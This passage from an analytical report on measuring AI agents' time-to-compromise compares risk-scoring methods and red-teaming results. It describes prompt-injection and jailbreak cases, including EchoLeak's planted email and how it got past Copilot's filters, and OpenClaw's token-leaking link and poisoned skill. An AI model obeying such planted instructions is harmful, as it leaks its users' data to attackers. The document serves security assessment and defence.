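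In 2018 and 2019, editors of OWASP's wiki repeatedly reversed each other's changes over whether low attacker skill should raise or lower the risk score. One argued that if a baby could steal every credit card number with a single click, the skill score should be 9, but the published scale gives unskilled attackers a 1, which lowers the risk. Another replied that the factor describes the people likely to attack, and that "ease of exploit" already covers how hard the attack is. The second editor's employer expected foreign governments to attack some of its systems but not its entertainment software, so the same bug would be riskier in the systems those governments wanted to enter. The methodology now opens with a disclaimer about the dispute, and OWASP no longer accepts edits on the subject.

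The second editor read the scale correctly, but the first found a weakness in it. If an attack needs no skill, the attackers' skill is irrelevant, but unskilled attackers still lower the average.

### FAIR compares the two kinds of skill

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be, avoids this problem by measuring the two kinds of skill separately. The first, which The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* calls "threat capability", covers the time, resources and technical ability that an attacker can apply, and analysts express it as a percentile of attackers. The second, "resistance strength", is the percentile of attackers that a system's controls can withstand. Vulnerability is the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength.

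Suppose the mail assistant's safeguards can withstand the least capable 60% of attackers, and its likely attackers are spread evenly between the 50th and 90th percentiles of capability. Three quarters of them are above the 60th percentile, so vulnerability is 75%. If they make four attempts a year, the owner should expect about three losses. In the example of the baby and the credit cards, resistance strength is close to zero and almost any attacker succeeds, so low attacker skill no longer reduces the risk much.

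These inputs are guesses, and The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* recommends entering ranges or distributions instead of single values and simulating the result many times. The taxonomy also warns against considering only the most capable attacker, who may be unlikely to attack. OWASP instead tells testers to use the worst-case group. For a system that anyone on the internet can reach, that could mean always choosing expert attackers, which would give every risk the same skill score.

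FAIR's main weakness here is that percentiles have no fixed unit. The Open Group compares resistance strength to the rated strength of a rope, which stays the same whatever weight hangs from it, but concedes that security controls have no equally well-defined scale. If a new AI tool made every attacker more capable by the same amount, their ranking wouldn't change, but the assistant's safeguards would withstand fewer of them. The analyst would then have to lower the assistant's resistance strength even though the assistant itself hadn't changed.

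FAIR also lets analysts estimate vulnerability directly as the share of attempts that end in a loss. For an agent, this is an attack success rate, so test results can replace the percentiles. However, the test participants must resemble the expected attackers, and contestants who have read the rules and can submit repeatedly may be quite unlike strangers who write to one company's employees.

### CVSS has no score for skill

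FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which β-TTC draws on, scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has no metric for the attacker's expertise. Scorers using version 3.1 already had to assume that the attacker knew the target's weaknesses well.

CVSS 4.0 accounts for attacker effort mainly through two metrics, which the security company Rapid7 (2023) lists in its guide. Attack complexity is low or high, depending on the protective measures the attacker must overcome. Attack requirements are none or present, depending on whether the attack relies on particular conditions. Earlier versions combined the two, and *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, presents the split as a remedy for the coarse choice between low and high.

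The attack complexity rating is still coarse. It would probably be low for the original mail assistant and high for the hardened one. The expert's ten days of work would be reflected only in that change, and ten months of work would result in the same rating.

Version 4.0 also introduced an optional metric, "Automatable", which records whether an attacker can automate the attack. FIRST explains that metrics in the supplemental group, including this one, do not affect the final score. A flaw that an attacker must exploit by hand can therefore get the same score as one that a program could exploit on thousands of systems. Rapid7 notes that the base score alone measures severity and shouldn't be used to measure risk.

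### The Graph of Effort

The "Automatable" metric does not specifically address automation by AI. Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, propose a score that does. They divide an attack into reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious content), delivery and exploitation. For each step, an analyst answers up to three yes-or-no questions:

1. Is there a ready-to-use AI model or tool for this step? If so, the step scores 0.
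2. If not, is there a dataset for training one? If so, it scores 1.
3. If not, is there an automatic way to generate the data? If so, it scores 2, and otherwise 3.

A low score means an attacker can use AI with little effort. The score for the whole vulnerability is the lowest score among its steps. If a step doesn't apply, analysts can set its score to infinity so that it is never the lowest.

Mehra and colleagues score two vulnerabilities. The first lets an attacker inject database commands through the login page of a service-desk program. Reconnaissance scores 2, because the attacker would have to train a model to recognise sites that run the program, but could collect the training data with a web crawler. Weaponization and delivery score 0, because a language model can write the malicious request. They skip exploitation, and the overall score is 0. The second vulnerability lets a logged-in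 user crash a Juniper network switch with one command. Reconnaissance scores 3, because finding out who owns such switches requires inside contacts or physical access. They skip the other steps, and the overall score is 3.

They justify the minimum by arguing that one step that AI makes easy affects the exposure of the whole vulnerability. But an attacker has to complete the steps in sequence, and easy delivery doesn't make it easier to find a victim. In the compromise graph from the previous section, the steps on a path add up, and the minimum applies only when choosing between paths, because an attacker would choose the easiest. For the hardened mail assistant, delivery is an ordinary email and scores 0, so the overall score is 0 no matter how hard the wording is to find.

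Taking the minimum also makes the result depend heavily on which steps the analyst skips. Mehra and colleagues skipped exploitation of the Juniper switch because simple automation suits it better than AI, but elsewhere in the paper they score easy rule-based automation as zero. The overall score was 3, and they say an analyst could ignore the flaw on that score alone. If they had scored the skipped step as zero, the overall score would have dropped to 0 and the flaw would have become a priority.

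Taking the maximum instead would give 2 for the login page and 3 for the switch, whether the analyst skips the trivial steps or scores them as zero. The maximum is a better estimate of the effort needed to automate the whole attack. The minimum only shows whether AI could help with at least one step, which will usually be true now that language models can draft so much of an attack. Mehra and colleagues themselves expect many vulnerabilities to get the same score.

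The method also assumes an attacker with unlimited resources and AI expertise, so it does not measure the skill required. The paper does not yet test whether low scores predict more AI-driven attacks. It proposes adding the answers to the CVSS code string, but abbreviates "Automation Tools" as AT, which version 4.0 already uses for "Attack Requirements".

### Averaging scores that only show order

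OWASP's scores are ordinal, meaning they rank the options without measuring the distance between them. Nobody has shown that the step from "no technical skills" (1) to "some technical skills" (3) is as large as the step from "some" to "advanced computer user" (5), but OWASP averages the scores as if those distances had been measured. Its worked example also gives motive a 2, although the only options are 1, 4 and 9.

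The numbers assigned to each rating can change which vulnerability ranks higher. OWASP scores "easy" as 7 for discovery but 5 for exploitation, and "difficult" as 3 for both. Suppose two flaws differ only on these factors. Flaw A is easy to discover and difficult to exploit, so it totals 10. Flaw B is difficult to discover and easy to exploit, so it totals 8 and ranks lower. If OWASP swapped the two values for "easy", both scales would still run from harder to easier, but B would rank higher, 10 to 8.

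Averaging also lets high scores offset low ones that should decide the rating. For example, a flaw may be practically impossible to discover, only theoretically exploitable and unknown to attackers. If the other five factors score 9, the average is still 6, which OWASP's method rates as a high likelihood of attack.

The same objection applies to Common Criteria's sums. It applies slightly less to time, since each month after the first adds two or three points, but expertise has no natural unit.

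The usual defence is that these numbers are for triage, to help a team with forty findings decide which to fix first. OWASP itself considers low, medium or high precise enough in general, and it encourages organisations to adjust the scores until the results match the judgement of a team of experts. The defence holds when one flaw scores at least as high as another on every factor, because renumbering the options without changing their order cannot reverse the flaws' ranking. It is much weaker for trade-offs like the one between A and B, where the ranking depends on arbitrary numbers.

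The Open Group considers an estimate precise enough if more precision would not change the decision. The mail assistant's skill score is precise enough, because the likelihood stays between 6.5 and 7.5, which is high, whichever skill level the tester picks. Its intrusion detection score needs more precision, because the likelihood is either high or medium depending on whether the tester scores detection as an unread log or as a detector of unknown quality.

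## Measuring how long an agent withstands attack

Under the standards in the previous section, much of the score depends on an assessor's guess about how hard an attack is. Testers can instead measure the difficulty by having people or programs attack the agent and recording how long it withstands the attacks. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same message can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so testers count attempts first and then convert them into time.

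### From attempts to time

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If p is the same every time and attempts don't influence one another, the probability of at least one success within k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average. An attacker who makes r attempts per minute therefore needs an expected time, in minutes, of

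T = 1/(p × r)

Suppose each message from a stranger has a 1% chance (p = 0.01) of getting the mail assistant from the earlier example to send him the supplier contract, and he can try a new message every 30 seconds. His chance of success within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. He needs 100 attempts on average, which take 50 minutes.

Individual times vary widely around that average. Half of all such attackers would succeed within 69 attempts, or about 35 minutes. This median is lower than the mean because a few very long runs pull the mean up. The luckiest tenth would succeed within 11 attempts, or five and a half minutes, while the unluckiest tenth would still be trying after nearly two hours. For an owner who wants to know how quickly an attack could succeed, the time for the luckiest tenth is more useful than the average.

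The rate of attempts matters as much as p. If the stranger has to send his messages to the owner's real mailbox, one for each morning's summary, the expected time is 100 days. If he can practise on a private copy of the assistant, it is 50 minutes. If he runs ten copies at once, it is about five minutes, although he still makes just over 100 attempts in total. Parallel attempts shorten the elapsed time without saving much money. They also give him fewer chances to learn, because ten messages go out before he sees any reply.

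### Tasks that never break

The formula is inaccurate when p differs between tasks. A second assistant could have the same average success rate of 1% if half of the attacker's goals had a p of 2% and the other half could never be achieved, perhaps because software outside the model blocked them.

| Attempts per task | Success if p is 1% for every task | Success if p is 2% for half the tasks and 0 for the rest |
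|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | just under 50% |

A tester who made ten attempts per task would see hardly any difference between the two assistants. With enough attempts, however, attackers will eventually break every task on the first assistant but never more than half of the tasks on the second. The second assistant's mean time-to-compromise is infinite, and its median is undefined. An average attack success rate therefore needs to be reported with the share of tasks that attackers broke at least once.

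Every test has to end, though, so testers can't tell a task that would never break from one that would have broken a day later. Statisticians call a trial that ends without success "censored", meaning that the tester knows only that the time to success is longer than the time spent.

Leaving out censored trials, in which the attacker stops before succeeding, makes an agent look weaker than it is. Suppose five people attack an assistant. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and two give up, after 15 and 60 minutes. The successful attacks took about 23 minutes on average. But all five people attacked for a total of 145 minutes and succeeded three times. If the chance of success per minute is constant, the best estimate of the mean time to compromise is 145/3, or about 48 minutes.

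The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, does not need a constant rate. At each success, it multiplies the share of trials still unbroken by the fraction of remaining attackers who did not succeed at that moment. One of the five attackers succeeds at 10 minutes, so the share falls to 80%. The person who quits at 15 minutes is no longer counted among the remaining attackers. One of the remaining three succeeds at 20 minutes, and the share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. One of the last two succeeds at 40 minutes, and it falls to 27%. The median is 40 minutes, when the share first drops below half, compared with 20 minutes among the successful attackers alone.

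The method assumes that attackers who gave up would have done about as well as those who carried on. This is doubtful for people, who often quit because they are stuck, but more plausible for programs that stop at a preset limit.

Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, used such a program. They measured how well agents resist users who want help with harmful tasks, and counted attack strategies instead of minutes. Their automated attacker could try up to ten strategies per task, with up to ten turns of conversation each, and stopped at the first success. From the results they calculated Dis(s), the probability that the attacker has succeeded by strategy s, and added up its values:

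RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD) is higher when an agent gives way sooner. Two agents could both give way on 80% of tasks, one always on the first of ten strategies and the other always on the tenth. They would have the same attack success rate, but the first agent would score 8 and the second 0.8. Tasks on which an agent withstands all ten strategies add nothing to its score, so there is no need to estimate when it would have given way. However, a score with a limit of ten strategies can't be meaningfully compared with one with a limit of twenty.

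### The attacker's budget and method

Every time-to-compromise figure therefore depends on the attacker as well as the agent. Talokar and colleagues scored how much of each harmful task the target completed, on a scale up to 100. Qwen3-Next, one target model, scored 35.1 when the attacker made a single request, 67.8 when it could try five strategies and 72.7 when it could try ten. With X-Teaming, an older attack program built for chatbots, the score after five strategies was only 27.0. Changing the attacker moved the score by 41 points, while doubling the number of strategies moved it by about five, which is within the margin of error.

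A tester who replays a fixed list of old attacks may learn little about an adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt based on the last response. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

The result also depends on who or what decides that an attempt succeeded. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated harmful requests many times without changing them. The success rate was 100% according to a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand. In the same study, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

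The judge's false positives matter more when a test allows many attempts. If the judge wrongly reports a success in 1% of attempts, an agent that nobody can compromise will still appear compromised in 63% of tests with 100 attempts. A real attack with p at 1% would produce the same result.

### What crowds of attackers achieved

The largest tests are public competitions with prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 language models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model on every type of task.

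Dividing those two totals gives a success rate of 3.4%, but the paper's average is 12.7%, probably because its denominator is user sessions, each of which can contain many attempts. Using 12.7% in the formula as the chance of success per message would make the time-to-compromise almost four times too short. By the paper's measure, indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of cases and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%.

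The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attack per task succeeded on 20% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the model. After 10 to 100 attacks per task, most models had failed on nearly all the tasks. These figures describe an attacker who already has a large collection of proven attacks, the situation that the 2005 model called Process 1.

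Dziemian and colleagues analyse a second Gray Swan competition, which covered only indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, its final reply to the user also showed no sign of it. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At one attempt every 30 seconds, the formula gives an expected time to compromise of 100 minutes for Opus 4.5 and six minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

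That calculation is misleading for Opus 4.5, because its scenarios resemble the second assistant in the table above. Participants made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If p were 0.5% in every scenario, they should have broken about 30, but they broke 13. Participants could choose which scenarios to attack, so uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the scenarios differed greatly in difficulty. The average time to break a randomly chosen scenario would then be much longer than 100 minutes, and perhaps infinite.

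A run of 324 failed attempts does not prove that a scenario is safe. If each attempt had a 0.9% chance of success, all 324 would still fail about one time in twenty.

Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, and concluded that even the more robust models remain susceptible under sustained attack. The trend supports that conclusion, but the count includes repeated successes in scenarios that attackers had already broken, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.5's attackers would eventually have broken the other 24 scenarios.

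Finding an attack was far harder than reusing it. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, p therefore rises from 0.5% for a typical attempt to 50% or more for a message that has already worked, and the expected time drops from 100 minutes to a minute or less. The hardened mail assistant's Common Criteria score similarly fell from 12 to zero once the attack's wording was public.

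Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models, so an attacker who can break it can often break the others with little extra work. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

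The skill behind the successes was also concentrated in a few people. One participant created the most versatile family of attacks, which worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes of wording. Three others each produced a smaller family alone. An average over all 464 participants is therefore a poor estimate of what an expert needs, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

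They describe their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single message, because participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually have to discover these details first. However, the rates aren't an upper bound for more skilled attackers, since the average includes thousands of poor attempts. The models date from 2025, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their extra filters, so the rates don't cover agents that have them.

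Developers also use automated attackers. Dziemian and colleagues mention Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing. One advantage of a program over a crowd is that the tester can fix the number of attempts beforehand and report success after one, ten and 100.

### Solve times for people and programs

Competitions count attempts, but few publish how long attacks took. An exception is Crucible, a free training site where people try to get language models to give up protected information or misuse connected systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of Crucible records, up to March 2025, covering 1,674 users, 30 challenges and 214,271 attempts. The attacker on Crucible is the user who types to the model, so the results are only indirect evidence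 about planted messages.

Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. The formula seems to explain this well, since users made about 32 attempts per challenge on average, and 32 attempts at 1.97% each give a 47% chance of at least one success.

The formula matches the site-wide average mostly by luck, and it can still be badly wrong about any given challenge. Success rates ranged from 28.14% per attempt on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, which drew 55,201 attempts. One user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the total. The site-wide p of 1.97% therefore doesn't describe the odds any particular user faced.

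The median time was 22 minutes for users who solved a challenge and 42 minutes for those who did not. Mulla and colleagues suggest that successful users often found an effective strategy sooner. Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern, since users may solve easy challenges quickly and give up on hard ones. The 22-minute figure is not the median time-to-compromise, because it excludes the cases in which the attacker failed, which were more than half of the total. If giving up counts as never succeeding, the median time-to-compromise cannot be calculated from these records. The recorded times also include breaks, so they measure elapsed time rather than time spent working.

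The paper's main finding is that automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones. Users who ran any automated sessions solved 69.5% of their challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Where automation was the only method, the figure was 76.9%. However, people who succeeded by hand were often faster, and they finished 5.2 times as fast in some challenges that require creative reasoning.

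This comparison doesn't show that an automated attempt is any better than a manual one. Programs make more attempts, and P(k) rises with k even if p stays the same. An attacker with a 47.6% chance of success would reach 69.5% by making 1.84 times as many attempts of the same quality. Some of the difference also comes from how sessions were labelled. Mulla and colleagues first marked sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after three tries counts as a manual failure. Users who can write an attack program also probably know more already. The finding is still useful to a defender, who cares whether attackers get in and not why, but it reflects attackers' persistence at least as much as their method.

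### AISI's expert hours

AISI measures attacker labour directly by having its staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with the second. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort.

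In the first test, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while in the second, the testers had to develop a new jailbreak. These tasks correspond to Process 1 and Process 3 in the 2005 model. Blocking only the known attack would also have forced the expert to develop another, so some of the increase might come from a single fix and might disappear once the new jailbreak became public. AISI's shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, gives the 40-fold rise without mentioning that the first attack was already known.

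Chance could also affect these times, because each appears to come from a single successful effort. If success arrives at a constant rate, one observation of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from two hours to more than 270. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because if both models took the same time on average, a gap of 40 times or more in this direction would occur only about 2% of the time.

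AISI qualifies this result by noting that its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. Simple, widely available attacks still worked on some recent models, and safeguards were often much weaker for other categories of request than for biology. Models whose parameters anyone can download were compromised very quickly, since users can remove their safeguards. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it gives no figure. It also notes that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

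For an agent's owner, the more relevant limit is that these tests concern a user who misuses a model. The stranger in the mail example needs no answers about biology and may not need a jailbreak. The hours show that determined work on safeguards can make one kind of attack take longer, but not whether the same work protects an assistant from an attack written into a stranger's email.

### Zscaler's sixteen minutes

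The *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026), from the security company Zscaler, describes tests of AI systems in more than 25 corporate environments. The testers ran some 222,000 attacks, about 199,000 of them without error. The median time to the first critical failure was 16 minutes. The quickest failure came after one second, 90% of the systems had failed within 87 minutes, and every system eventually failed at least once.

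If all the systems had the same constant failure rate, it would take 3.32 times as long for 90% of them to fail as for half (the ratio of ln 10 to ln 2). The median was 16 minutes, so 90% would have failed within 53 minutes. It actually took 87 minutes, which suggests that some systems were much tougher than others. But a tenth of 25 systems is only two or three, so a couple of slow cases could account for the whole difference.

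Zscaler also reports that the first test uncovered a critical vulnerability in 72% of the companies, which makes the 16-minute median harder to interpret. If most systems failed during their first test and the median failure came at 16 minutes, then a "test" must be a long series of attacks. The time to first failure would then depend on the order of the attacks and how fast the scanning program sends them. If the program sent its most effective attacks first, the median for the same systems might be two minutes.

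The case study never defines "critical failure". The highest failure rates were for bias (49%) and off-topic replies (47%). A category called "competitor check" had a rate of 45%, compared with 33% for privacy violations and 30% for phishing. These rates cover all failures, so they don't show which ones Zscaler counted as critical. But a biased answer is forbidden output, the mildest of the end points set out at the beginning, and praising a rival's product doesn't give anyone control of anything. If Zscaler counted failures like these as critical, the 16-minute figure is almost no help in estimating how long it takes to make an agent send out a contract.

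The wording grew stronger as the number spread. Zscaler's press release describes 90% of systems as "compromised" in under 90 minutes. CIO Dive, a trade publication, wrote more cautiously of a first "major failure" and mentioned the biased and off-topic replies. In July 2026, *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises* (Underhill, 2026) gave the same 16 and 90 minutes for a different exercise, in which Zscaler spent 90 days using Anthropic and OpenAI models to look for weaknesses in whole company networks. It is unclear from the article whether Zscaler measured the times again, and a reader would conclude that AI attackers take over companies in about 16 minutes.

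Zscaler sells protection for AI systems, including red-team testing, and promotes these products in the last pages of its report. That gives readers reason to want details about its figures, but the report provides few. The case study doesn't identify the systems or give the rate of attack. One chart lists a sample size of 135,443 for each of eight attack strategies, which would total more than a million attacks in a data set of 222,000. The tests are reasonable evidence that corporate AI systems quickly fail some check when a program sends them many attacks, but an assessor shouldn't use 16 minutes as an agent's time-to-compromise.

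### The same model in different agents

Most of these tests rank language models, but owners deploy agents, and the software around the model can change the outcome. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to tools and memory. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that lets a model operate a computer. The other five (AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw) are related commercial products. The evaluation used 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the course of an intrusion, from gathering information to disrupting a business.

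Information gathering succeeded most often, at an average rate above 65%. Wang and colleagues say this is because listing a network's machines or accounts is also ordinary administrative work, which makes it hard to forbid. Later stages succeeded less often on average, but each product had its own weak spots. Attackers obtained credentials from QClaw in 85.71% of the relevant cases and extracted data in 80%. With AutoClaw, they gained higher privileges in 70%.

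The most informative comparison is between two frameworks running the same model, Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw carried out lateral movement, spreading from one machine to others, in 8.33% of cases, while KimiClaw did so in 66.67%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive controls. If each case ran once, those percentages correspond to one and eight cases out of 12. Even with so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time, so the framework very probably matters. A smaller difference between models is less certain. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-Mini leaked no data and Kimi K2.5 leaked data in 20% of cases, which may be a difference of only one or two cases.

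A model's result in a competition or in its developer's tests therefore does not transfer to every agent built on that model. An assessor needs to test the finished agent with its real tools and permissions, and retest it when the model or the framework changes.

Wang and colleagues report outcomes but not attempts or times, so their rates can't be converted into a time-to-compromise. They also found that later stages become easier once an attacker has gathered information, so multiplying the rates for successive stages would underestimate the chance of a complete intrusion.

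## Why attacks through an agent need few steps and little time

An intruder who wants a supplier contract from a company's network usually has to work through several stages, each of which takes time and may require a different skill. The intruder first needs a foothold, such as a stolen password or a malicious program on one employee's computer. If that employee can't open the contract, the intruder must gain higher privileges, move to the machine that stores the file, and copy it out.

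The stranger in the mail example can get the same contract with one message, because the assistant already has the access the intruder would have to gain.

### The stages that disappear

| Stage | Conventional intrusion | Attack through the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | Steal a password or run a program on one computer | Send a message that the assistant reads and obeys |
| Privilege escalation | Gain the right to open the contract | None, because the assistant can already open it |
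| Lateral movement | Reach the machine that stores the contract | None, because the assistant is already connected to it |
| Theft | Copy the file out past the network's defences | Have the assistant mail it |

An agent removes the middle edges of a compromise graph, so only four steps remain: the attacker places malicious content, the agent reads it, the agent obeys it, and the result leaves the system. A fraudster who emails a human clerk faces the same four steps, but a clerk takes longer to act and may call the supplier first.

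A conventional intruder also has to hide, often for days or weeks. A theft that finishes within a minute can often skip this difficult step. In Wang and colleagues' tests of QClaw, credential and data theft often succeeded, and information gathering succeeded in 88% of cases, but evasion, such as tampering with logs, succeeded in only 35.7%. If the stages were independent, a chain of information gathering, credential theft and data theft would succeed 60% of the time, and adding evasion would reduce that to 22%.

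Some attacks through agents have many stages. Brodt and colleagues compared 36 incidents and demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 covered two or three of their seven stages, while several later ones covered five. Their abstract gives at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, which fits their table of incidents, but their introduction gives at least 15. The added stages mostly let an attack last longer or spread further, which a single theft doesn't require. Some of these stages also take the attacker almost no effort. They count an email as achieving persistence if it simply stays in the mailbox until the agent retrieves it, and planted text can make the agent list the files and tools it can access.

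### Preparation, waiting and execution

The time for a whole attack is the sum of its stage times, which fall into three groups:

T = preparation + waiting + execution

Preparation covers finding a weakness, then writing and placing the message. Waiting lasts until the agent reads the message, and execution runs from that moment until the attacker has the result. In the mail example, preparation took twenty minutes, waiting took 63 hours and execution took less than a minute.

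Attackers can shorten the wait by messaging more targets. Suppose each owner asks their assistant for a summary once in an eight-hour working day, at a random time. A message sent to one owner at the start of the day waits four hours on average. If the attacker sends it to 100 owners, the first assistant reads it after about five minutes on average.

The message may also fail, so that the attacker has to try again. The chance that one message works is

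p = p(read) × p(obeyed) × p(gets out)

where each factor assumes that the step before it succeeded. If every attempt costs one wait of length w, and execution takes almost no time, the expected total is

T = preparation + w/p

If the assistant reads 80% of the stranger's messages, obeys a quarter of those, and can send anything to anyone, then p is 20%. At one summary a day, the stranger needs five days on average after preparation. Like the earlier formula for repeated attempts, this assumes that attempts are independent.

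### EchoLeak

Preparing an attack can take far longer than carrying it out. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, later named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who cannot use Copilot but can send an employee an email. The email contains instructions worded as ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot can retrieve the email together with internal files and put confidential details into a web address, which the employee's software then contacts automatically. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything.

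The attack had to get past Microsoft's classifier to catch planted instructions, its filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and its list of permitted web domains. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said his team took about three months to reverse engineer Copilot (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

The length of the wait is less clear. Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which would make the wait very short. In Reddy and Gujral's account, nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot something, which might be minutes or days later. Execution then lasts about as long as Copilot takes to answer.

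Only the discoverer of EchoLeak has to spend three months searching for the attack. Spread over 1,000 mailboxes, that comes to about two hours each, and a second attacker who obtained the finished message would need no search. Recording the time-to-compromise as "three months" would therefore overstate the protection, although "seconds" would leave out almost all of the discoverer's time.

Fixing the flaw took five months by Gruss's count, longer than the reverse engineering took. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could fix the flaw for everyone at once, without asking customers to install anything.

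### OpenClaw and "in seconds"

MITRE (2026), a non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four cases involving OpenClaw in February 2026. Researchers, not criminals, found or demonstrated all four.

| Date (2026) | Way in | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Control pages that owners had left open to the internet | Stored credentials and full control of the agent's container |
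| 26 January | An add-on, or "skill", with hidden instructions | The ability to run any code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | A malicious link | Commands on the host computer, outside the agent's sandbox |
| 3 February | A web page with planted instructions | Lasting remote control of the agent |

MITRE concluded that the most dangerous attacks on such platforms may abuse trust, configuration and autonomy, turning "features" into complete compromise paths "in seconds". The cases support the part about features, since installing skills, remembering instructions and running commands are all things OpenClaw is supposed to do.

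There is less evidence for "in seconds", and it covers only execution. MITRE gives a time for one attack, the malicious link, which takes milliseconds after the click. It doesn't say how long the researchers' search took or how long it takes until somebody clicks. MITRE also reports more than 4,000 downloads of the poisoned skill within an hour, but the researchers had exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, so the number may not represent 4,000 potential victims.

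MITRE mapped the cases to ATLAS techniques, seven of which it counted as new. Direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration were among the most common. Changing the configuration is especially useful to an attacker because it can switch off safeguards that would block later stages. The attack of 1 February combined configuration changes with malicious links and escape to the host computer, and MITRE's table of countermeasures lists all three as "still under investigation".

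That attack exploits a publicly registered software flaw, CVE-2026-25253. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a link without checking it and sent the owner's access token to that server. An attacker with the token could connect to the owner's OpenClaw, change its sandbox and tool rules, and run commands. Restricting OpenClaw to connections from the same computer didn't prevent this, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. The corrected version came out on 30 January, according to The Hacker News (2026).

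This attack exploits an ordinary programming error of the kind that the 2005 model was designed to count, so the attacker doesn't have to fool a language model. The agent makes the flaw worse because its token gives access to so much.

The OpenClaw flaw has a CVSS score of 8.8. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The published ratings for both flaws list attack complexity as low, so EchoLeak's score does not reflect the three months of reverse engineering. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the EchoLeak attack (Genevois Informatique, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025) but not the OpenClaw attack (MITRE, *CVE-2026-25253*, 2026), probably because the latter needs a person to click. CISA rated the technical impact of the OpenClaw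 flaw as total and that of EchoLeak as partial, so EchoLeak is easier to repeat but gives the attacker less control.

### What NVIDIA's testers kept finding

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests in which the company's AI Red Team, whose members pose as attackers, tried to misuse a range of agents. Most of the agents took requests through a chat system. Those that proved exploitable usually had the same faults:

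- The agent had no access control, so people could use it without authorisation.
- Its tools could run arbitrary code.
- It could open network connections to any destination.
- It could read passwords and access tokens in plain text.

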